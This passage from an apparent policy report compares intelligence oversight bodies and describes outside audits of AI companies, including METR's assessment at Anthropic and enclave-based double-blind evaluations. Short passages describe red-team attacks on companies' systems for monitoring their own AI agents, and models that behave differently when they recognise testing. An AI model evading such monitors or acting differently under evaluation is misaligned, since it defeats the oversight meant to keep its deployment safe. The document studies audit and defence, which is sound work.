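| 10 and 11. Complete overdue reviews and prevent new delays | Accepted, and they say the reviews are complete |
| 12. Base the rules on intrusion, however the services obtained the data | They will consider it for the new law |
| 13. Keep data for less time during technical preparation | Accepted, with room to keep some data briefly |

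The rejected recommendation, in which CTIVD asked for a way to decide when datasets need to be assessed together, may be the most relevant to AI. If one dataset links names to telephone numbers and another links telephone numbers to places, neither reveals where a named person sleeps, but a model that combines them could. The ministers replied that the rules require a separate assessment of each dataset, and that assessing all of them together would put even harmless ones under heavy restrictions. The second point would be a good objection to a rule that datasets must always be assessed together, but CTIVD had not asked for one.

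The ministers also disagreed with CTIVD's criticism of how the services decide what data counts as public. They cited report no. 74 and the explanatory notes to a criminal procedure law to argue that leaked data and data for sale may count as public, even when few people can afford the price. CTIVD does not consider this unlawful, but notes that the people in a leaked dataset did not choose to publish their details. Whether data is for sale is therefore a poor guide to how intrusive it is to use.

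### Public reports and secret annexes

Dutch ministers must send a CTIVD report to parliament with their response by a fixed deadline, which makes it hard for them to withhold an embarrassing audit. CTIVD delivered the bulk data report on 11 June 2026, and the deadline was 23 July.

CTIVD keeps operational detail out of the public text and, where necessary, puts it in a secret annex. The annex to report no. 74 describes the services' working methods in more detail. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over de inzet van virtuele agenten* (2024), on agents who work online under assumed identities, has an annex about acquiring data on online marketplaces. In both reports, CTIVD states that the annex describes no unlawful acts that the public text omits.

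Readers of the public part of report no. 74 can check the legal standards, the committee's reasoning, and whether the conclusion follows from the findings. They can also see that the MIVD had an exception for fighters and judge whether the law permits it. Anyone can later compare the recommendations with what ministers did.

But readers do not learn the names of the tools or their suppliers, so they cannot test the same products or find out whether a supplier has a record of selling bad data. They also cannot check whether the annex supports the public findings, or whether CTIVD kept its promise about unlawful acts. CTIVD distinguishes unlawful conduct from careless conduct, such as poor procedures, and in these two reports the promise covers only unlawful conduct.

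The bulk data report has no secret version or annex, and CTIVD states that it includes everything unlawful or careless that it found. The report is a strong example of how much an auditor can publish about secret systems. Some of the findings are vague, however. CTIVD reports "several" cases of unauthorised access but does not give the number of employees or searches involved. It could probably publish those totals without revealing what anyone was looking for.

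### Relying on the services' own controls

Review bodies cannot check every search or alert. Under *system-based oversight*, they examine whether an intelligence service's own controls prevent, detect and report mistakes, and then test some of the results. Tax authorities do something similar when they check a large company's accounting system and a sample of its receipts.

This approach can cover far more activity than inspecting individual cases, and it makes the service responsible for finding its own errors. But the reviewer may miss the same errors the service misses. For example, a compliance team might report 20 unauthorised searches in a year. If its controls catch 80% of such searches, the true number is 25; if they catch only 10%, it is 200, but the reviewer receives the same 20 reports either way.

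The Dutch services discovered most of the unauthorised access themselves and reported it to CTIVD, so their controls worked at least some of the time. But CTIVD also found that recognising bulk data depended heavily on employees' judgement. Team members had to suspect that a dataset might qualify and register it with a specialist team. If nobody did, the dataset could escape the special rules and be missing from the records that reviewers rely on.

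An independent sample can reveal such gaps if the logs are good enough. A reviewer could take 1,000 searches from the raw logs and check whether each employee had permission at the time, but CTIVD found that Dutch logs often could not be used to check this. The reviewer could also plant harmless test cases, such as a search by an account whose permission has expired, and see whether the service's controls report them. For an AI system, the reviewer could similarly insert known errors and count how many the analysts catch.

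Reliable checks after the event may soon matter more in the Netherlands. A separate commission, the TIB, now reviews the legality of many surveillance operations in advance and can block them, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). DutchNews (2026) reports that the government wants to let both services track and collect data on people they consider a threat without prior permission. The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, says this is needed against "obvious adversaries", such as Russia, China and hackers who attack Dutch infrastructure. On 20 October, CTIVD and the TIB jointly called the proposed law unbalanced because it would expand powers while eroding safeguards.

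### Britain: inspections and a guide to proportionality

In Britain, overseers approve some surveillance in advance and inspect it afterwards. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge. Judicial Commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. Inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) visit the intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies, where they examine applications and records and question staff. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires those bodies to provide information and assistance, which can include access to their systems.

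Lawmakers did not write these powers with AI models in mind. A judge can stop an agency from collecting data by refusing a warrant, but the agency may not need a new warrant each time it runs a new model on data it already holds. Inspectors would then have to discover the model during a visit and know what to ask about it.

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel advises the Commissioner and the judges on how changing technology affects their work. In November 2022 it published its *Proportionality aide memoire*, a list of factors for judging intrusion in data collection and analysis. These include the seriousness of the possible harm, the urgency of the need and what the data is for. The panel lists training sets for machine learning among the possible purposes, so it expects people to consider training when they weigh the value of data. The Dutch services, by contrast, keep some "supporting" uses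 outside the normal rules.

In April 2025 IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel added a guide for AI, the *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). The panel developed it with experts from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI (IPCO, 2025). The guide covers models built from data and sets out questions for four stages: concept, development, operation and the use of results.

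UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers* summarises some of the framework's considerations for agencies. At the concept stage, an agency considers whether AI is necessary and appropriate, and how it will test and retrain the model. At the development stage, it considers the sensitivity and volume of the data, possible biases and how much of the data people will inspect.

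An agency might want a model that finds discussions of weapons in intercepted calls. At the first stage, it might ask whether a simple keyword search would do the job. At the second, it might ask whose calls it would use for training and whether staff would have to listen to them. Once the model was running, an inspector might ask how many of the calls it flagged were about hunting or video games. If most were, staff would be listening to many private conversations for little benefit, and the model could be disproportionate even if it occasionally found something important.

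Greenberg reports in *IPCO's Tech Advisory Panel Releases AI Assessment Framework* that Muffy Calder, the panel's chair, describes the aid as "practical and comprehensive". It is useful for deciding what to examine, but it is not yet a set of audit criteria. The panel says the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality, so an agency that ignores it breaks no rule. It is unclear whether inspectors use it. IPCO could turn the aid's questions into criteria by requiring agencies to answer them in writing before using a model and to give inspectors the supporting evidence.

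Most of the panel's other work is not public. According to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*, much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, and the Commissioner decides what to release. The panel does provide details of its interests for IPCO's website, which helps outsiders spot a member with ties to a supplier.

### How the three compare

| | Canada (NSIRA) | Netherlands (CTIVD) | Britain (IPCO) |
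|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | All information except Cabinet confidences, with direct or directed access to systems in technical reviews | Records and staff, with direct searches of the services' systems in the bulk data audit | Records and staff, with access to systems where inspectors need it |
| **Technical expertise** | A permanent programme of technical reviews | Reviewers able to search the services' systems, though no published model tests | Inspectors, with advice from an expert panel |
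| **Power to compel change** | Recommendations | Mostly recommendations, with binding powers over complaints and the retention of some bulk data | Judges can refuse warrants, while inspections lead mainly to recommendations |
| **Publication** | Letters opening reviews, and reports without sensitive details | Full reports with ministers' replies, sometimes with a secret annex | An annual report through the Prime Minister, who can withhold passages, and selected advice |

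Canada has the best formal arrangement for examining an AI system, because technical reviewers can inspect the system directly and the agency cannot limit them to documents. The Netherlands has published the most useful evidence. Britain has the most specific public questions about AI, although no agency has to answer them. An auditor could combine all three approaches, since Canada's right of access does not prevent NSIRA from using the British questions or reporting as fully as the Dutch CTIVD.

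The watchdogs differ less in binding power than they appear to, because the Dutch watchdog, CTIVD, has rarely used its own. Since July 2024, CTIVD has been able to overrule a minister who extends the life of a bulk dataset that the services obtained through special powers, such as hacking, though the minister can appeal. CTIVD has never had to use this power, but in one case it warned a service that it might, and the service withdrew its request and did not keep the data beyond the original limit. CTIVD's complaints department has issued only one binding ruling, in 2022, when it ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets after a complaint by Bits of Freedom.

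The threat of a binding decision evidently works, but it does not cover some cases where it is needed. CTIVD cannot overrule the services' decisions to keep datasets they bought or received from partners, although it found that these more often contain highly sensitive data. None of the three bodies has a clear general power to switch off an inaccurate model.

Ordinary recommendations can still gain some force. When a Dutch minister accepts one, CTIVD treats it as part of the legal standard in later audits. If a service promised better logs and failed to deliver them, CTIVD could find in the next audit that it had acted unlawfully, although the same failing had earlier counted only as carelessness. Other review bodies could copy this practice with little effort.

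### Burden, delay and leaks

The Dutch ministers accept most of CTIVD's criticism but object to the work involved. They argue that a patchwork of rules creates administrative pressure, which leads to mistakes. Better logs require changes to old computer systems, and tracing every piece of data takes storage space, money and staff. They also want the definition of bulk data to leave the services some operational flexibility.

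CTIVD partly agrees about the patchwork. It recommended a single approach based on how intrusive the data is, which would be simpler than separate rules for data the services bought and data they obtained by hacking. The services are also developing an application that automatically limits access to the duration of a permission. Employees would no longer have to remember to remove a colleague's access, and auditors would have better evidence.

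The burden of checking a new tool is easy to exaggerate. When the Dutch services bought search software, they assessed whether it would expose their operations or staff. They could have examined the data's reliability and the effect on other people's privacy as part of the same assessment.

Delay is a fair objection to prior approval, because an attack may happen before a commission can meet. It applies less to audits of systems already in use, since the work need not stop during the audit. But slow audits are also a problem. The MIVD had been using its search tools for two or three years when CTIVD examined them. CTIVD announced the bulk data investigation in September 2024 and finished it in June 2026. In that time, a service could have replaced an AI model several times. NSIRA's short technical reviews could help if it publishes the results promptly.

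The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss. Each additional person with access to secrets might reveal them, and a complete record of which source supported which intelligence report would be valuable to a foreign spy. The Dutch ministers list security requirements among the difficulties of tracing data in this way. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working inside the agency's systems and leaving the data there, as directed access allows. They can also keep names and methods out of their reports, as CTIVD does. The agencies' existing logs are sensitive too, but leaving them incomplete also creates a security risk, because a service that cannot tell whether an employee was entitled to open a file will find it harder to catch a spy among its own staff.

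## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: access and redaction

When the Dutch services bought search software, neither service understood it well enough, and vendors could be reluctant to explain how they put the data together. An intelligence service that runs a commercial language model has the same problem on a larger scale. The company that built the model chose the training data, ran the safety tests and knows which faults remain. A review body may have every right to search the service's computers but not the company's. Part of the audit therefore has to take place at the company, usually on the company's terms.

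In 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, carried out an assessment at Anthropic. It shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot by working inside an AI company, though little of the evidence may reach the public.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR wanted to know whether the company's AI was improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI helping with the research. METR did not compare Anthropic's conduct with standards of rights or fairness, so this was not an ethical audit, but an ethical auditor would face the same questions about access, independence and publication.

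Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used at each stage, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

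METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most employees, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try them. It therefore had wide contextual access but not even black-box access to the newest models. That was reasonable for a study of research speed, but an auditor checking whether one of those models treated people unfairly would have had to run it.

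Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The figure of two is therefore a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, some of it secret.

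METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's researchers did not agree on the share. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run. An auditor who relied only on interviews could easily have overstated the effect.

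### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. In the opening statement of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research.

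METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table where they have to trust METR, which they could not do if Anthropic had deleted the passages without disclosure.

Readers can still check the argument from test scores and see how much the result changes under other assumptions. They can also rely on METR's statement that the conclusions are its own, which its conduct partly supports. METR criticised the company that had given it access, and disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check halfway through. That check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the cancellation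 is not evidence of a bad result.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so readers cannot test METR's view of the bottlenecks. They also cannot fully examine METR's estimate of AI's share. Both matter for what happens next. For example, the acceleration may end by itself if a shortage of computing power soon slows the research.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. However, the report covers how companies supervise agents, which they may have less reason to hide than how they train models.

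### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators information that it will not publish. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

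Anthropic had reasons beyond profit to withhold the information. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing a guide to faster research would have worked against that. Even people who distrust Anthropic might not want every competitor to have the information. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to control what investors and rivals learned.

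Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Financial auditors apply detailed rules that other accountants know, so an investor can understand their opinion without reading the ledgers. But there are no settled methods for assessing whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, so two competent evaluators could study the same evidence and disagree, and outsiders would have no way to tell who was right.

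Cotra's argument is strongest where the evidence needs the most interpretation, which is probably also where companies most want secrecy. The best compromise is to redact less from the version given to regulators or legislatures than from the public one. The fear of helping competitors justifies keeping training details from the public, but hardly from a regulator or legislature that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and suggests that legislators should want to see METR's full report.

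Someone independent should also review the redactions. Under the terms of the assessment, METR could report them but not overrule them. An evaluator that objects too often risks losing access next time, as METR acknowledged.

### The August risk report

METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

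The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But many readers would have assumed the figure was well below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. An auditor of a security agency should likewise compare the agency's classified assessment of a system with what the agency tells parliament.

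METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger becomes serious, so low present risk does not excuse failing to notice that it has been crossed.

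In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found weaknesses in the same section of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey. The survey had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the evaluators did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of the report.

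### Why testing from outside is not enough

In their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests, partly because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a model fails dangerously on one input in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. A tester with access to the model's parameters can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and use them to guide the search.

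White-box access also lets auditors briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether safety training has hidden abilities that someone who stole the model could recover in the same way. A model's outputs are a poor guide to why it produced them. A model that ranks travellers unfairly may give a reasonable explanation that has little to do with how it reached the ranking. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, data and development methods, because these help them decide where to look and explain what the tests find.

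Later work inside companies supports the argument for wider access. Based on scores for released models alone, one could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed apart from one jump. Mowshowitz thinks the scores for Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's *Updates* records two exercises in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The first was at Anthropic and the second, with a colleague from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities that a customer using a chatbot would have had almost no chance of finding. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

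Models that recognise when someone is testing them weaken behavioural evidence further, because they may act differently in real use.

Black-box tests are still useful because they are inexpensive, outsiders can often repeat them, and they can document a harmful output even when its cause is unknown. A good black-box test can prove that a system fails in a particular way, but not that the system is safe.

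### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell readers how much an audit can establish. Under its definition, an outside party conducting a frontier AI audit rigorously checks whether what a developer says about safety and security is true, and measures the developer's systems and conduct against the standards that apply. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper defines "frontier" systems as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

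The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be. The last column of the table shows what the auditor must still take on trust at each level.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off, plus selected documents and interviews | The company's written statements are true, and nothing important lies outside the audited system |
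| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of training data and logs, records of computing power and past incidents, and interviews across the company | The samples are typical, and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, more continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any area of concern | The company has not hidden something well enough to defeat these checks |
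| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance, with checks designed to catch active deception | The checking technology itself works |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable in the first half of 2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels.

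METR's assessment does not fit neatly into the scale. Its length, interviews and internal data resemble AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor would also examine the models and repeat some of the company's own tests. An AAL-2 rating also shows only how much the auditor saw, not how much the company allowed the auditor to publish. A second rating for the share of important evidence that outsiders can check would help.

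The levels apply to whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the overall danger. A developer might have one carefully controlled public model and a dozen internal versions with fewer safeguards, or it might change a filter the week after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when a condition no longer holds. If auditors tested a model without internet access, for example, their finding would lapse the day the company connected the model to the internet.

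To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and a developer. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

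Payment is only part of the problem. METR took no fee, but Anthropic chose it as the evaluator and controlled its access. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. A waiting period would be a stronger safeguard, but it could be hard to enforce in a field with so few qualified people. Some of the proposal's contributors also have an interest in the outcome, since they work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits.

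### When the customer is a defence ministry

An audit of a developer's public model may not apply to the version a defence ministry uses. Companies make special versions for government agencies, sometimes with different safeguards, and may install them in data centres the customer controls. The auditor would first have to confirm that the model being audited is the one the ministry uses. If that version runs on a classified network, the auditor and any company engineers who help would also need security clearances.

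The audit criteria would change as well. A developer may promise that its public model will refuse to help plan an attack, and a civilian auditor would treat any such help as a failure. But a ministry may want that help for lawful operations, so the auditor of its version would have to apply the law of war, domestic law and the ministry's own rules, as well as the developer's safety policy.

The company and the ministry could then both want to redact the report, the first to remove passages that might help its competitors and the second to remove those that might help an enemy. Each might be able to justify its own cuts, but the combined cuts could leave almost nothing. The full version would have to go to someone outside both organisations, such as a review body or a parliamentary committee. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing complete reports with company boards and, in some cases,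 regulators, but a company's board has no reason to see how an army uses its product.

The main difficulty is that the vendor knows the model and the agency knows how it is used, but both may be unwilling or legally unable to share what they know. Suppose a vendor finds that its translation model mistranslates 2% of sentences in news articles and 15% in recordings of informal speech, but publishes only the first figure. An intelligence service then uses the model to translate intercepted phone calls. Because the service cannot see the second figure and the vendor cannot hear the calls, both can truthfully say they know of no problem with the translations.

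The same gap may explain why Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. The Air Force faced it as a customer, and complained to GAO about its suppliers' proprietary models.

One auditor with access to both sides could compare the vendor's test results with a sample of the calls. If secrecy rules prevent this, two auditors could divide the work. The auditor at the company would list the conditions under which the model is reliable, such as the languages, kinds of recording and lengths of text that the company had tested. A cleared auditor at the agency would check the agency's use of the model against that list. The company would not learn about any operation, and the agency would not need to see the training data. The list would have to be specific, because "suitable for translation" would give the second auditor nothing to check. Cryptographic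 proofs may eventually let a vendor demonstrate some facts about a model without disclosing the model itself.

### Audit rights in the contract

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. If it waits until something goes wrong to ask for logs, it may find that the vendor has deleted them or has no duty to provide them. GAO found that the Pentagon did not require officials to collect lessons from their purchases, so other offices may repeat the mistake.

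Maven combines Palantir's system with Anthropic's Claude, which complicates access rights. A clause that gives the Pentagon access to Palantir's records may not cover Anthropic's unless Palantir has to impose the same duty on its suppliers. Without that requirement, an auditor could see which passages Maven sent to Claude, but not why Claude summarised one of them wrongly.

A useful contract would require the vendor to:

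- give a named independent auditor access to the exact model in use, its test results and its known faults
- keep logs and earlier versions of the model for an agreed period, including after the contract ends
- warn the agency before it changes the model, and allow time for new tests
- place the same duties on its subcontractors
- limit its redactions to defined categories, with someone independent to settle disputes.

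The contract should name a review body or inspector general that can exercise audit rights without the agency's permission. If only the agency holds those rights, the officials who chose the system can decide not to have it audited.

Vendors may charge more for such terms or refuse them. When only a few companies can supply a suitable model, an agency in a hurry may drop the terms. If offices negotiate separately, a vendor could also offer weaker terms to whichever one needs the model soonest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for defence and health. Under a common rule, a vendor would have to accept the audits or lose the whole government market.

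### Whether the law requires an outside audit

The main 2025 laws on frontier AI developers do not require a full outside audit. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer could comply by disclosing that none did. New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

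The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the European Commission can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. But signing is voluntary, and evaluating a model is narrower than auditing the company that made it.

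Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge may lead to more assessments like METR's, but it is not a law. It is less clear whether any other state or country passed a stricter law in 2026. Even a law requiring audits of every frontier developer might not cover a version of a model built only for a defence ministry, unless legislators wrote it to do so.

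## Experiments in checking a model without revealing it

Suppose a review body wants to test a vendor's translation model on 500 real intercepted messages. If it submits them through the vendor's ordinary service, the vendor can read them. If the vendor hands over the model instead, it risks losing the product it sells. Having one auditor work at the company and another at the agency would let each side keep its material private, but then nobody could test the model on the intercepted messages.

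Civilian evaluators have a similar problem, because a developer that has seen the test questions may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. Researchers have tried cryptographic commitments, secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, which let an auditor check a claim while the model, the tests or both stay hidden.

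### Fixing the model with a commitment

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing a single number in a model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. To commit to a model, the vendor combines it with a long random value, *r*, and publishes the result:

commitment = hash(model, *r*)

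The vendor keeps the model and *r* secret. If someone later disputes which model the vendor committed to, the vendor can show both to a cleared auditor, who repeats the calculation. A vendor that has swapped the model cannot produce a match.

The random value *r* prevents outsiders from confirming a guess about what the file is. Without it, if an intelligence service used one of ten models that anyone can download, an adversary could hash all ten and see which string matched.

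The vendor must publish the commitment before it learns what the tests are, or it could adjust the model to pass them before committing. The auditor can also commit to the tests, so that the vendor can later confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the score. A commitment doesn't show whether the model is good, so someone still has to run the tests.

### An audit inside an enclave

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. It uses this key to sign an *attestation*, which contains a hash of the software running in the enclave. Anyone can check that the signature is genuine using certificates the manufacturer publishes. If the software is public, an outsider can also build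 a copy from the source code, hash it and check that the hashes match.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit protocol around this hardware. With public commitments added at the start, an audit of the translation model would go like this:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model, and the review body publishes one to its test code and the 500 messages.
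2. The enclave starts up with public software and creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data for the enclave, but the private key needed to decrypt the data never leaves it. The enclave issues an attestation that covers both its software and its public key.
3. The vendor and the review body each check the attestation. The vendor then encrypts the model and sends it in, and the review body does the same with the tests. Each also sends its random value.
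4. The enclave decrypts everything, checks it against the commitments and runs the tests in a sandbox, a restricted area from which the vendor's or auditor's code cannot tamper with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test code produces one overall result, such as "15% of sentences mistranslated". The enclave signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model and the tests, publishes it and shuts down, which erases its memory.

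| Party | What it sees | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own model and the result | The messages and the test code |
| Review body | Its own tests and the result | The model's parameters |
| Owner of the machine | Encrypted data, and when the audit took place | The model and the tests |
| Public | The commitments, the enclave's software and the signed result | The model and the tests |

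The single result protects both sides but limits what the auditor can learn. An error rate of 15% could reflect clumsy grammar or translations that add threats nobody made. The review body would need to read the translations to find out which, so the parties would have to agree in advance to let the enclave release them to the review body.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. The enclave could not use a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs such models, so the model ran at only 1.84 tokens (fragments of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of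 8 minutes.

Those tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its test on an ordinary processor without an enclave. That test was almost as slow as the one in the enclave, at 2.04 tokens a second, so the enclave itself caused little of the delay.

The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, while the full version on the graphics processor answered 58.9%, though other settings differed too. The protocol lets a vendor prove that the compressed model came from the full one, then deploy the full model and cite the audit of the compressed one. That proof doesn't show that the two models behave alike, so an auditor should insist on testing the version that people will use.

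Newer hardware has removed much of this problem. Nvidia's H100 graphics processor can run as part of an enclave, reportedly with less than 5% overhead. The largest models need several graphics processors, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span more than one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that can span several, because it also encrypts the links between the processors.

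### From a rehearsal to a proprietary model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave audit in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that each side used a public substitute for its secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. They ran the test on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

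The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what the enclave would run, even though the data was five rows that nobody needed to protect. With real secrets, lawyers and security officers would presumably take much longer to agree.

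On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of an AI model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's parameters and Google could not see their prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was small and more than a year old, though its developers call it "frontier-class". Google has not disclosed its size, but it fitted on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

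The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with unused prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so they learned more than a single score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues published no scores, running times or prices in their 2026 report, so outsiders can assess the method but not how safe the model is or what an audit costs.

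The method has to deal with secret code as well as secret data. Google's software for running the model contains trade secrets, but hidden software could copy the prompts and send them out. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data outside the enclave. The enclave checks this before either side approves the code.

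Google's software relied on proprietary functions that were too much work to replace, so the partners could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also cannot reproduce every piece of the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Enclaves are meant to protect users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against them. In these tests, Google was both the cloud provider and the company under evaluation. The setup made it much harder for Google to see the prompts, and there is no sign that it tried to. But a review body with classified tests should want to run the machine and verify the attestation itself, or have a different company do so.

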